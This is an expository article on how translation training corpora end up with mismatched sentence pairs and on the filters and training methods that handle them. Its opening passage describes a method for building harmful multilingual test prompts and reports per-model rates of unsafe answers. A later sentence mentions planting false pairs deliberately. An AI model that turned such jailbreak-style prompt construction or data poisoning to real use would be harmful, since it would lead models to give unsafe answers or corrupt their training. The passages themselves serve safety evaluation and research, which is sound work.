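*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) describes a way around both the refusals and the softened translations. An LLM replaces the words that make a request harmful with a placeholder, such as one for an illegal substance. It then translates the remaining text, which is harmless by itself, and fills the gap directly in the target language. The LLM never translates the harmful phrase, so a mistake like the one with "hot-wire" is less likely. A different LLM then checks that the finished prompt is fluent and still harmful, meaning that a model that complied would give an unsafe answer.

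The method produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English prompts, and a separate test set covers 60 languages. It also fills the same gaps with harmless words to produce benign prompts, which are used to check whether a model refuses too often.

Safety experts who spoke the languages made 600 judgments in 11 of them. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, often because a prompt still sounded harmful after the substitution. So the method preserves harmful intent well but sometimes fails to remove it when it should. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for excessive refusal may therefore be too high. In training, the same label errors could teach a model to answer questions that it should handle with care.

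Safety still varied by language with these prompts, and not always in the expected direction. Olmo 3.1 gave unsafe answers to none of the 200 original English test prompts but to 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the English prompts but only 5.3% of the translated ones. The method checks that translations preserve harmful intent, so mistranslation is less likely to explain these differences than it would be with MultiJail.

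### Unsafe answers and pretraining data

None of these studies traces an LLM's unsafe answers to mismatched pairs in its pretraining data. The faults in MultiJail are in test prompts, and CultureGuard and PolyGuard deal with data for fine-tuning guard models. The closest evidence is M2M-100's toxic outputs, but M2M-100 is a translation model. An LLM's training data also contains toxic language in ordinary text, so an insult in its answer need not come from a sentence pair.

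Someone could also plant false pairs on purpose, and a model would learn from them just as it does from accidental ones.

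## Which filters find mismatched pairs, and which pairs do they miss?

Before training, developers usually filter a parallel corpus by testing or scoring each sentence pair and discarding those that fail or score lowest. Filters differ in what they compare, so one may catch an error that another misses.

A good test case from Meng and colleagues' simulated noise pairs the German "Brüssel, 17 März 2015" with the English "Brussels, 4 May 2011". Both sides are well formed and name the same city, and only the date is wrong.

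### Surface rules

The filters that need the least computation check only the form of the text. *Mobilizing the Archive* lists a typical set of rules, which remove a pair if either side contains only digits or punctuation, if one side is more than twice as long as the other, if both sides have at most two words, or if the two sides are almost identical. A language identifier then checks the language of each side.

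The Brussels pair should pass all of these rules, since the German side has 21 characters and the English side 20. The language identifier might reject it by accident. *Dual Conditional Cross-Entropy Filtering of Noisy Parallel Corpora* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2018) reports that the tool picked a language more or less at random for text with many digits. But it could just as easily reject the correct translation, "Brussels, 17 March 2015".

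A rule that compares the numbers themselves would catch the error, because 17 and 2015 don't match 4 and 2011. The same rule would miss "17 May 2015", where only the month is wrong, and it would reject a good translation that writes "five" for "5" or "3 pm" for "15:00".

Looser number rules can miss the error. *MERIT* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project on translation from Southeast Asian languages into Chinese, compares the proportion of digits on each side. In the Brussels pair, digits make up 28.6% of the German characters and 25.0% of the English ones, a difference of 3.6 points. For the correct translation the difference is 2.5 points, so this measure barely separates the two. *MERIT* combines it with several other measures and then applies a quality scorer trained on expert ratings.

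Repetition within a corpus can also reveal a wrong detail. In *Get away with less*, Yadav and Shrivastava (2026) found that Samanantar, a large English–Hindi corpus, pairs "she won two gold medals" with four different Hindi sentences, including one about two bronze medals. Their filter discards every pair in which a sentence has more than one translation, because it can't identify the correct one. The rule would catch the Brussels pair if the corpus also contained the correct version. But it also removes good pairs, such as the one whose Hindi sentence says the person got a gold medal twice.

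This, together with rules on script, length and the number of sentences, cut the corpus from 8 million pairs to 1.85 million. The resulting model still did slightly better, scoring 53.13 instead of 52.43 on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding filter scores a pair by how close its two sentence embeddings are, often with the margin score used in mining. The filter needs no clean parallel text for the language pair, as long as the encoder represents both languages well.

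The Brussels pair gets a high score because Meng and colleagues chose the English side for its LASER score. Both sides contain a city followed by a date, so most of what an encoder represents is the same.

The evidence on numbers is mixed, however. *A comparison of data filtering techniques for English-Polish LLM-based machine translation* (del Pozo Lérida, Kois and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier test by Bane and colleagues on ten types of error. LASER and two other embedding methods did particularly well at finding number mismatches, although a filter based on a translation model was better overall. The evidence may be mixed because a changed number lowers the similarity a little, which would be enough to rank the altered sentence below the original, but perhaps not below every correct translation with freer wording.

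Encoders can also give high scores to particular kinds of bad pair. *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared LASER-3, LaBSE and XLM-R, a general multilingual language model, on three language pairs from CCMatrix and CCAligned. Each encoder ranked certain noisy pairs highly, so the choice of encoder affected which errors reached the translation model. The simplest such error is copied text, which appeared in the top-ranked CCMatrix pairs that Ranathunga and colleagues examined.

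Simple rules can remove many of these pairs. Adding the rules improved the translation models and narrowed the gap between encoders, and annotators found far fewer noisy pairs among the top-ranked ones. In one set of samples without the rules, 18% to 42% of LaBSE's selections were noisy, depending on the language pair.

However, the share of completely wrong translations often rose after the rules were added. This makes sense if the selection has a fixed size. When a rule removes a copied pair, the next pair in the ranking replaces it, and the rules don't check whether the replacement's two sides mean the same thing.

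Two encoders can score sentence pairs similarly and still select data of different quality. Del Pozo Lérida and colleagues used LASER and LaBSE to filter 700,000 English–Polish pairs, mostly medical text and film subtitles, and trained translation models on the 60% or 20% that each encoder scored highest. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81. With 20% of the data, the LASER selection reached 17.11 BLEU, random selection averaged 16.80, and the LaBSE selection reached 16.38. The differences are small, and the team trained only one model on each filtered set, but these results give no reason to assume that an embedding filter is better than random selection.

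### Translation models in both directions

Another approach is to ask how well a translation model could have predicted each sentence from the other. Junczys-Dowmunt trained one model from German to English and another from English to German on clean text. Each model *M* gives a pair a cross-entropy, written $H_M(y \mid x)$, which is the usual training loss divided by the length of the target sentence. The value is low when the model finds the target sentence probable. Dual conditional cross-entropy combines the values from the two models, *A* and *B*:

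$$\text{score}(x,y) = \exp\left(-\left|H_A(y \mid x) - H_B(x \mid y)\right| - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(H_A(y \mid x) + H_B(x \mid y)\right)\right)$$

A perfect pair scores 1. The first term lowers the score when the two models assign the pair different probabilities, and the second lowers it when both assign the pair a low probability.

The method can detect the wrong date in the Brussels pair, but the same error is harder to detect in a longer sentence. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the two directions have equal cross-entropy.

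| Pair | Token probabilities | Cross-entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Brussels pair, 5 tokens | All 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Brussels pair with the wrong date, 5 tokens | Two at 0.9, three at 0.01 | 2.81 | 0.06 |
| Wrong date in an otherwise literal translation, 30 tokens | 27 at 0.6, three at 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Correct but freely worded translation, 30 tokens | All 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

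Because the score averages over the whole sentence, three wrong tokens out of thirty can worsen it less than a translator's unusual choice of words. A cut-off of 0.35 would remove the good translation and keep the one with the wrong date.

The first term helps detect missing content. If the English side lacks a clause, a model can easily predict the short English sentence from the full German one, but it can't predict the extra German clause from the English. Suppose the cross-entropies are 0.4 and 1.2. Their average alone would give a score of 0.45, and the difference lowers it to 0.20.

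Junczys-Dowmunt tested the method on raw ParaCrawl data by selecting 100 million words with different filters and training a German-to-English model on each selection.

| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 16.2 |
| Random selection after language identification | 26.6 |
| Language identification and embedding similarity | 34.5 |
| Language identification and dual cross-entropy | 35.1 |
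| The same, without the difference term | 33.8 |
| Dual cross-entropy without language identification | 15.4 |
| Clean text, without ParaCrawl | 33.9 |

Without language identification, the method did worse than random selection, probably because a copied sentence is easy to predict in both directions. Language identification alone added more than 10 points, but it removed nearly 70% of the pairs. In Khayrallah and Koehn's sample of raw ParaCrawl data, only 23% had text in the wrong language, so this filter probably also removed many pairs in the right languages.

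This kind of filter needs good translation models before it can clean the training data for a new one. Junczys-Dowmunt trained the two models on a million clean sentence pairs. *Parallel Corpus Filtering via Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) rules out such methods for its own setting, where only noisy data was available.

### Classifiers trained on bad pairs

A classifier learns to separate good pairs from bad ones using examples of both. Bicleaner, the tool used to filter ParaCrawl, identifies noisy pairs with rules, then trains a classifier to distinguish them from the rest, according to *Low-Resource Corpus Filtering using Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2019). Bicleaner and the newer Bicleaner AI score each pair between 0 and 1.

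Such a tool is probably best at finding errors like those it was trained on. If most of its bad examples are unrelated sentences, it can learn to accept any two sentences on the same topic, and it would then accept the Brussels pair.

In *Detecting Fine-Grained Cross-Lingual Semantic Divergences without Supervision by Learning to Rank*, Briakou and Carpuat (2020) therefore trained a classifier on small differences. They altered good translations to varying degrees and trained a version of BERT, a language model often used for classification, to rank less altered pairs above more altered ones. The model can also label individual words, so in principle it could flag the date in the Brussels pair.

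To test it, they had people mark differences in meaning in English–French pairs and the words responsible for them. Ranking detected small differences more accurately than a strong sentence-similarity model. Of the trained filters described here, this one most closely matches the partial mismatches in web corpora, but its training examples are artificial. Meng and colleagues point out that deleting or replacing words doesn't guarantee a fluent or realistic sentence, whereas real mismatches are usually both.

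### Quality estimation and yes-or-no questions

Reference-free versions of COMET, such as the one used to filter LLM training data in *Just Go Parallel*, are called quality estimation models. They learn mainly from human ratings of real translations. A machine translation system would rarely translate "17 März 2015" as "4 May 2011", so these models may have been trained on few such errors. Their single score also combines meaning and style, so a fluent sentence with the wrong date could score higher than a clumsy one with the right date.

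A more direct approach is to ask an LLM whether two sentences are translations of each other. Kasela, Braga and colleagues (2025) did this in *DIETA*, a project that built a small Italian–English translation model. They had Phi-4, an LLM from Microsoft, answer only yes or no for each pair in their corpus, and discarded the pairs that got a no. About 208 million pairs remained.

An LLM should be able to see that the dates in the Brussels pair differ. It's less clear whether it would reject a pair with a missing clause, because the prompt doesn't specify how complete a translation has to be. Since the LLM answers only yes or no, developers also have no score they can use to make the filter stricter or looser. Kasela and colleagues didn't measure how often the answers were right, and they trained none of their five models on the unfiltered pairs, so the effect of this step is unknown.

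### A test with known mismatches

Meng and colleagues tested four filters (LASER, COMET, Bicleaner AI and XLM-R) on sentence pairs they already knew to be matched or mismatched. They took 2,000 clean German–English pairs from a news test set and added 2,000 mismatched pairs with the same German sentences. In one version they shuffled the English sentences. In two others they used their simulated mismatches, selected with LASER in one and COMET in the other. Each filter scored all 4,000 pairs, and the researchers counted the lower-scoring half as noisy.

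LASER did best on the shuffled pairs, with 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the test labelled exactly half of the pairs as noisy, LASER kept 480 of the 2,000 false pairs and rejected 480 of the 2,000 clean ones. On the false pairs that shared meaning with the source, all four filters performed close to chance.

Even 76% is surprisingly low for random pairs, because good encoders rarely choose the wrong partner for a German sentence from a small set of English ones. Finding one cut-off that works for every sentence is harder, which may explain part of the gap, but the exact percentages are probably a poor guide to other filtering set-ups.

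Meng and colleagues chose the false pairs because they scored well on LASER or COMET, which partly explains why those filters failed to reject them. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Bicleaner AI and XLM-R were not used to choose the pairs and also failed to reject them. The simulated pairs don't look more like translations than real mismatches do, since human raters found even more shared meaning in misaligned pairs from ParaCrawl.

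The training experiments are a second check because they include raw ParaCrawl data, which was not selected to fool a filter. Meng and colleagues also trained models on the corpora that were half noise after removing the lowest-scoring half of the pairs.

| Language pair and noise | No filter | LASER filter | COMET filter | Clean half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, raw web data | 29.6 | 30.0 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
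| German–English, LASER-selected | 30.5 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 32.0 |
| German–English, COMET-selected | 30.0 | 30.2 | 29.6 | 32.0 |
| English–Sinhala, raw web data | 19.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 | 20.8 |
| English–Sinhala, LASER-selected | 18.0 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| English–Sinhala, COMET-selected | 14.2 | 16.3 | 13.8 | 20.8 |

On raw web data, filtering with LASER recovered only 0.4 of the 2.4 BLEU points lost in German–English and 0.2 of the 1.8 lost in English–Sinhala. Filtering with COMET made both models slightly worse. Both filters did poorly on natural noise as well, although raw web data also contains copies and text in the wrong language, which a simple language check would have removed.

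The last row supports the objection in part. Filtering with LASER recovered about a third of the loss that COMET-selected pairs had caused in Sinhala, but made results worse when LASER had also selected the pairs. So a second filter of a different kind can catch some of what the first one misses. This matters for mined corpora because a developer who cleans CCMatrix with LASER is reusing the encoder that selected its pairs.

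### What the shared tasks established

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run several competitions on filtering. In 2018, the organisers supplied raw German–English ParaCrawl data with a billion English words. Each team scored every pair, and the organisers trained statistical and neural systems on the highest-scoring 10 million and 100 million words. Of the 48 submissions, Junczys-Dowmunt's came first in three of these four settings and third in the other.

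That competition showed that a well-chosen part of a very noisy crawl can be more useful than a standard clean corpus. It also showed that quite different methods can perform almost equally well. In the neural setting with 100 million words, the top five submissions scored between 31.76 and 32.05 BLEU.

The ranking changed in the 2019 task, which paired English with Sinhala and Nepali and had little clean data. With 1 million words selected, the winning submission for both languages relied mainly on LASER, which could already represent these languages to some degree because of its multilingual training. The submission beat the next best by 1.4 BLEU in Sinhala and 1.3 in Nepali. *Low-Resource Corpus Filtering using Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, which describes the submission, also reports results for dual cross-entropy, whose translation models needed 100 training passes over the small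 clean corpus.

The 2020 task covered Khmer and Pashto. The 2023 task covered Estonian and Lithuanian, and teams had to find the sentence pairs in web documents as well as filter them.

These competitions judged filters by the translation quality of the models trained on the filtered data. Most developers care about translation quality, but it is a poor measure of how well a filter catches partial mismatches. In Briakou and Carpuat's later experiments, replacing a phrase in a fifth of the training pairs lowered BLEU by less than a tenth of a point. A filter that caught every wrong date could therefore have scored almost the same as one that caught none.

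### LLM judges compared with older filters

Two comparisons from 2026 that include LLMs don't show that they are generally better filters. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* tested nine scorers on professional translations between 204 language varieties, or 41,412 translation directions. Since the translations were good, a reliable scorer should have rated them close to 1. The table shows the average scores for seven of the nine.

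| Scorer | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | Quality estimation | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | LLM judge | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | LLM judge | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | LLM judge | 0.49 |
| CometKiwi | Quality estimation | 0.33 |
| xCOMET | Quality estimation | 0.32 |
| Bicleaner AI | Trained classifier | 0.21 |

Small LLMs did about as well as the best quality estimation model and much better than CometKiwi. But the test contained no bad translations, so it shows which scorers would reject good pairs, not which would catch bad ones. A program that gave every pair a score of 1 would have beaten them all, and the two larger Qwen models could have scored lower because they were stricter. The low figure for Bicleaner AI is also weak evidence of how well it does its usual job of filtering pairs with English on one side, since only about 1% of the directions include English.

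The paper advises against averaging the scorers because the average of all nine was only 0.46. That figure is necessarily the average of the nine individual results. Each scorer might catch different errors, and the figure doesn't show whether combining them would be better at rejecting mismatches.

Nehrdich, Allport and colleagues (2026), in *Mitrasamgraha*, compared two ways of cleaning a Sanskrit–English corpus of 391,548 pairs. In the first, they removed pairs with very unequal lengths, then translated the Sanskrit with a model trained on the corpus. If the output differed too much from the English side, they also translated the sentence with Google Translate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and deleted the pair only if its English side matched none of the three translations. This removed about 6% of the corpus.

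For the second cleaned version of the corpus, Gemini 1.5 Pro cleaned and corrected the pairs directly. The team then gave the model examples from each version of the corpus as it translated. Gemini scored 37.07 on chrF with the original corpus, 36.94 with the version cleaned by rules and translation models, and 35.81 with the version it had cleaned itself.

This result is a reason not to let an LLM rewrite a corpus unchecked, but it doesn't show that LLMs are bad at spotting mismatches, because Gemini was editing pairs as well as judging them and its edits could have caused the drop. The first method also depended partly on an LLM's translations. No published study appears to have compared LLM judges with older filters on a set of known partial mismatches, the comparison developers of web corpora most need.

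### The cost in good pairs

Every filter removes some good pairs. If a filter's scores don't separate good pairs from bad ones, removing the lowest-scoring fifth of a corpus has the same effect as deleting a random fifth. The share of bad pairs stays the same, and the model has less training data. This loss does little harm for major languages, which have plenty of data, but it is often harmful for low-resource languages.

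Meng and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 20% of pairs from released corpora in seven languages. The misalignment rates in the table come from Kreutzer and colleagues' audit, and the last three columns give BLEU scores.

| English into | Training pairs | Misaligned | No filter | LASER | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 5 million | 10% | 41.1 | 41.8 | 41.6 |
| Spanish | 5 million | 22% | 21.6 | 22.5 | 22.2 |
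| Turkish | 5 million | 44% | 23.5 | 23.2 | 23.7 |
| Belarusian | 1.1 million | 10% | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Sinhala | 210,000 | 62% | 7.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Swahili | 130,000 | 11% | 13.0 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| Khmer | 60,000 | 18% | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Filtering raised the score slightly in French and Spanish but lowered it slightly in all four languages with the least data. In Swahili, the cut-off was part of the problem. Removing 20% of the corpus means removing 26,000 pairs, but only about 14,000 were misaligned, so even a perfect filter would have discarded some 12,000 pairs that were not misaligned.

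That can't explain the Sinhala result, where more than 60% of the pairs were misaligned and a good filter could have removed 42,000 misaligned pairs without removing any correct ones. Either the scores ranked Sinhala pairs badly, or some of the misaligned pairs still contained useful material.

Scorers tend to be less reliable in languages they don't cover. In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Qwen3-4B gave professional translations an average score of 0.85 when its documentation listed both languages, 0.65 when it listed only the target language, and 0.41 when it listed only the source. In 18% of translation directions, all nine scorers averaged below 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5, which might be reasonable for French, would discard many good translations in those directions.

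Yet strict filtering can work in a low-resource language if the corpus is huge and most of its pairs are wrong. Ranathunga and colleagues found that models trained on only the 25,000 highest-ranked pairs sometimes beat models trained on the whole corpus. For English–Sinhala and English–Tamil, the highest-ranked NLLB pairs produced better models than a human-curated corpus. These selections kept less than 1% of NLLB, whereas Meng and colleagues kept 80% of a much smaller corpus.

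Ranathunga and colleagues paid translators to correct the top 25,000 NLLB pairs, which removed nearly all the wrong translations. But this took almost as long as translating the sentences from scratch, and the gain in translation quality was too small to justify the expense.

A filter can also remove one kind of content more than others. Del Pozo Lérida and colleagues tested MUSE, which compares embeddings of individual words, and found that it gave low scores to short sentences full of medical terms. After training on the fifth of the corpus that MUSE ranked highest, their model translated "meningococcal disease" into Polish as a disease of the prostate gland. The model had made almost the same mistake before any medical training, but a model trained on a random fifth got the term right.

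## Can training tolerate the errors that filters miss?

Some training methods can undo part of the damage from mismatched pairs that stay in a corpus. When Meng and colleagues trained models on web corpora in seven translation directions, the best method raised the average BLEU score from 17.1 to 18.2. Filtering with LASER or COMET raised it only to 17.2.

A partly false pair may be worth keeping because most of it is true. In the ParaCrawl pair that turns alcohol poisoning into hunting, only one of the five Dutch words is wrong. A filter has to keep or discard the whole pair, but a translation model learns one word at a time, so a training method can treat the wrong word differently from the rest. Briakou and Carpuat point out that a wrong word can also do harm as context. In this pair, the model learns to predict "is" with "hunting" as the start of the sentence.

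### Ignoring suspicious words

Truncation skips the parts of the training data that the model predicts worst. Kang and Hashimoto developed it for writing news headlines in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020). They read 300 headlines from a standard dataset and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article, like a translation with added content. Those headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others.

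Their method trains on all the data at first, because losses mean little in an untrained model. It then sets the loss to zero for a fixed share of examples, the ones with the highest loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = \begin{cases} -\log P(y \mid x) & \text{if } -\log P(y \mid x) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold τ moves during training so that the share stays the same. Combined with a step that rejected improbable outputs, the method produced headlines that readers rated 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search. Human-written headlines got 3.63, probably because so many of them added facts.

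This version drops whole examples, so it has the same drawback as a filter. Meng and colleagues describe and test truncation at the level of single words. But a low probability doesn't show that a word is wrong, since there may simply be many good ways to continue the sentence. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, therefore use a measure that takes all the model's predictions into account:

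$$e_t = \lVert P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x) - q_t \rVert_2$$

Here $P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)$ is the list of probabilities the model gives each word in its vocabulary, and $q_t$ is a list with 1 for the word at position $t$ in the corpus sentence and 0 for all others. The error norm $e_t$ is the distance between the two lists.

Suppose the word in the corpus has a probability of 0.01. If 99 other words have the same probability, the error norm is √(0.99² + 99 × 0.01²), or about 0.99. If one other word has all the remaining probability, the error norm is √(0.99² + 0.99²), or 1.40, close to the maximum of 1.41. The loss is the same in both cases, but the model is confident in a different word only in the second. An untrained model spreads its probability over many words, so every error norm is near 1, and a threshold above 1 excludes nothing until the model has learned something.

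Meng and colleagues checked how well the error norm separates misaligned words from clean ones. Two of them labelled 480 misaligned and 1,557 clean tokens in simulated mismatches and correct pairs. The misaligned tokens had an average error norm of 1.13, compared with 0.32 for clean tokens in the same sentences. This large gap appeared in mismatches that LASER had rated highly.

Although the averages differ, the error norms of correct and false words overlap. In one correct pair, the German means that the speakers will keep following a topic with great attention, and the English reads "continue to closely monitor developments". The words "closely", "monitor" and "developments" all had error norms above 1.35, higher than the average for false words. Meng and colleagues suggest that such words are hard to learn. The English is also a free translation, and a model that gives high probability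 to a literal one will have high error norms on these words. Truncation may therefore remove good, idiomatic wording along with the errors.

Li and colleagues tested error-norm truncation by adding two kinds of noise to a million English–French pairs, neither of which resembles a fluent but mismatched pair. When they added half as many untranslated copies as clean pairs, ordinary training scored 28.6 BLEU, loss truncation 29.4 and error-norm truncation 32.4. When they added only a tenth as many, error-norm truncation did worse than ordinary training (33.3 against 34.9). When the noise was target sentences with their words in random order, error-norm truncation gained at most 0.9 points.

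### Correcting the target

Ignoring "hunting" stops the model from learning the wrong word but doesn't teach it the right one. Meng and colleagues' alternative, self-correction, replaces the word in the corpus with a blend of that word and the model's own prediction:

$$q' = (1-w)\,q + w\,p$$

Here *q* is the list with 1 for the word in the corpus, *p* is the model's list of probabilities, and *q′* is the new target. The weight *w* depends on how confident the model is and how far training has advanced:

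$$w = (1 - H(p)) \times \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-6\left(\frac{t}{T} - 0.6\right)\right)}$$

*H(p)* is the entropy of the prediction, which is low when the model is confident. It must lie between 0 and 1 for the formula to work. The fraction *t/T* is the share of training completed. The second factor is 0.03 at the start, 0.14 after 30% of training, 0.5 after 60% and 0.92 at the end.

The table applies this to the first word of the Dutch sentence about hunting. The model's probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token. With an entropy of 0.2, *w* is 0.4 after 60% of training and 0.73 at the end.

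| First Dutch word | In the corpus | Model's prediction | New target, *w* = 0.4 | New target, *w* = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacht ("hunting") | 1 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Alcoholvergiftiging ("alcohol poisoning") | 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| All other words | 0 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

At *w* = 0.4, "Jacht" is still the main target, but the correct word gets about a third of the weight. If the model's prediction stays the same, the correct word gets more weight than "Jacht" after about three-quarters of training. The targets for the correct words in the sentence hardly change. If the model gives the Dutch word for "is" a probability of 0.95, its target at *w* = 0.4 falls from 1 to 0.98.

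The full method also sharpens the model's prediction before blending, by shifting more probability to its top choice. The sharpening grows stronger during training.

### Labelling the words that don't correspond

Briakou and Carpuat leave the sentence pair as it is and add a label to every word on both sides, either "equivalent" or "divergent". In the Dutch example, the correct labels would mark "alcohol poisoning" and "Jacht" as divergent and the rest as equivalent. The model receives the source labels as extra input and has to predict the target labels as well as the target words:

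$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, z_{<t}, x, \omega) \; - \; \sum_{t} \log P(z_t \mid z_{<t}, y_{\le t}, x, \omega)$$

The source labels are ω and the target labels are *z*. The first sum is the usual translation loss, except that the model also takes the labels so far as input, and the second is the loss for predicting the labels. When the trained model translates a new sentence, every source word gets the label "equivalent", which steers the model towards the kind of translation that words with that label had in training.

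The labels come from Briakou and Carpuat's earlier classifier for small differences in meaning. The classifier is not very accurate, with an F1 score of 45 out of 100 for individual words, but its labels still helped. The table shows BLEU scores for models trained on 0.75 million equivalent WikiMatrix pairs, with and without 0.93 million divergent ones.

| Training data | French–English, TED talks | English–French, TED talks | English–French, medical |
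|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs only | 32.88 | 33.53 | 39.63 |
| Divergent pairs added, no labels | 31.40 | 29.53 | 38.00 |
| Divergent pairs added, with labels | 32.57 | 31.60 | 39.30 |

Labels recovered most of the loss in two columns and about half in the other, but leaving out the divergent pairs worked better in all three. The case for keeping mismatched pairs is stronger when there are fewer of them. With 0.37 million divergent pairs, the model trained with labels scored 40.30 on medical text, 0.7 points more than the model trained only on equivalent pairs. Labels also made repetition loops rarer and brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

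### Results on web corpora

Meng and colleagues compared truncation and self-correction on the ParaCrawl and CCAligned data they had used to test filters. The misalignment rates again come from Kreutzer and colleagues' audit, and the other figures are BLEU scores.

| English into | Misaligned | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Error-norm truncation | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
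| French | 10% | 41.1 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 42.3 |
| Turkish | 44% | 23.5 | 23.8 | 23.9 | 24.2 |
| Spanish | 22% | 21.6 | 21.9 | 22.0 | 22.8 |
| Belarusian | 10% | 9.9 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| Sinhala | 62% | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Swahili | 11% | 13.0 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Khmer | 18% | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Average | | 17.1 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 18.2 |

Self-correction did best in every direction. Truncation made almost no difference on average, even though Meng and colleagues reported the best result from three truncation rates. In Sinhala, both kinds of truncation lowered the score by a full point. Meng and colleagues argue that this happens because a model with little correct data never learns enough to tell which words to ignore.

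It is less clear that self-correction helped by correcting mismatches. Swahili gained the most, though only 11% of its pairs were misaligned, while Turkish and Sinhala, with far more misaligned pairs, gained less than a point. Blending in the model's own predictions also softens the training targets, which can keep a model from becoming overconfident on a small corpus, even a clean one. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use blending for this purpose, but don't examine whether it explains their gains. Running self-correction on a clean corpus of the same size would separate the two explanations.

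Another of their experiments does suggest that self-correction helps with mismatched pairs, at least for German to English. They replaced 30% of a clean corpus with false pairs selected using LASER, then tested the model on 1,000 clean and 1,000 misaligned training sentences, scoring both against the true translations. Self-correction improved the translations of the misaligned sentences by up to 1.5 BLEU and hardly changed those of the clean sentences.

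When half of the corpus was false, self-correction recovered between 30% and 79% of the BLEU points lost to the false pairs. It did best on LASER-selected errors in Sinhala, raising the score from 18.0 to 20.2, compared with 20.8 for the clean half alone. For COMET-selected errors in Sinhala, it raised the score only from 14.2 to 16.2, about the same as with a LASER filter (16.3). Error-norm truncation never recovered more than a third of the loss.

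### When the model's own judgement is wrong

Truncation and self-correction both assume that the model's prediction is more reliable than the corpus when the two strongly disagree. This assumption is reasonable for scattered errors but not for recurring ones.

A model trained on many pages from the imagined hotel site, which always puts Bern in place of Basel, might give "Bern" a probability of 0.90 and "Basel" 0.05. The false pairs would then look correct because the model's prediction agrees with them. If the corpus also contains a correct hotel page, the word "Basel" there has an error norm of about 1.31, so truncation would probably ignore it. Self-correction with *w* = 0.73 would change the target to 0.66 for "Bern" and only 0.31 for "Basel". Both methods would then help preserve the error by reducing the correct page's influence on training.

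The training schedule makes the model more likely to learn recurring errors. Meng and colleagues concede that the model could learn noise early in training, when their method still relies on the corpus. The correction weight *w* is at most 0.14 for the first 30% of training, so the model has plenty of time to learn a recurring error before correction has much effect. In a small corpus, it also sees each pair many times and may memorise even isolated errors. Meng and colleagues argue from their consistent gains that the problem is minor, but their simulated mismatches would rarely show it because they used each false target only once.

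Complete mismatches could also be difficult for methods that judge one word at a time. The first few words of an unrelated sentence should have high error norms, but once the model has those words as context, it can assign quite high probabilities to the remaining wrong words.

Labels from a classifier avoid this circularity because they don't depend on the translation model's own predictions. But the classifier can miss the same kind of error throughout the corpus.

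### Preference training and LLM translators

No published study appears to have tested error-norm truncation or self-correction on an LLM translator. Li and colleagues did use truncation to train a version of GPT-2, but on English Wikipedia text rather than translations. Recent work on LLM translators has mostly turned to preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse translation of the same sentence. Tang and colleagues used this loss, with an extra term that gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in quality:

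$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_p \mid x) - \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y_p \mid x)}{P(y_d \mid x)}\right)$$

The better translation is $y_p$ and the worse one is $y_d$. As before, σ converts a number into a probability, and β sets the strength of the preference. The first term trains the model to produce the better translation, and the second widens the gap between the two translations.

Tang and colleagues used ALMA-7B-R to translate millions of English sentences and a quality estimation model to find hallucinated translations. For each hallucination, they sampled 40 alternative translations from ALMA-7B-R and used LaBSE to select the best. Every target was the model's own output, so no mismatched web pair could enter at this stage. Training the model to prefer the selected translations over the hallucinated ones cut the average hallucination rate from 0.127% to 0.005%. Training only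 on the selected translations, without the preference term, cut it to 0.078%.

This is strong evidence about severe failures but weaker evidence about small changes of meaning. Depending on the language, 58% to 86% of the original hallucinations were repetition loops. When Tang and colleagues lowered the detector's threshold to include milder errors, the reduction shrank from 96% to 75%.

Uhlig and colleagues applied preference training to conventional translation models because parallel corpora differ in several ways from the translations people prefer. The causes include slight mismatches that filters miss, machine-translated text, less skilled translators and the unnatural style of many human translations. They had a 500-million-parameter model translate each source sentence 65 times and used CometKiwi to choose the preferred version. In a human evaluation of 100 sentences per language,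 the weighted error score fell from 6.3 to 5.2 in Japanese and from 6.4 to 5.0 in Lithuanian, although neither language was in the preference data. A separate English–German model improved while fitting its original training data less well, with perplexity rising from 7.2 to 9.4. They take this as evidence that the corpus differs from what people want in a translation. The results don't show how much of the difference is due to mismatched pairs.

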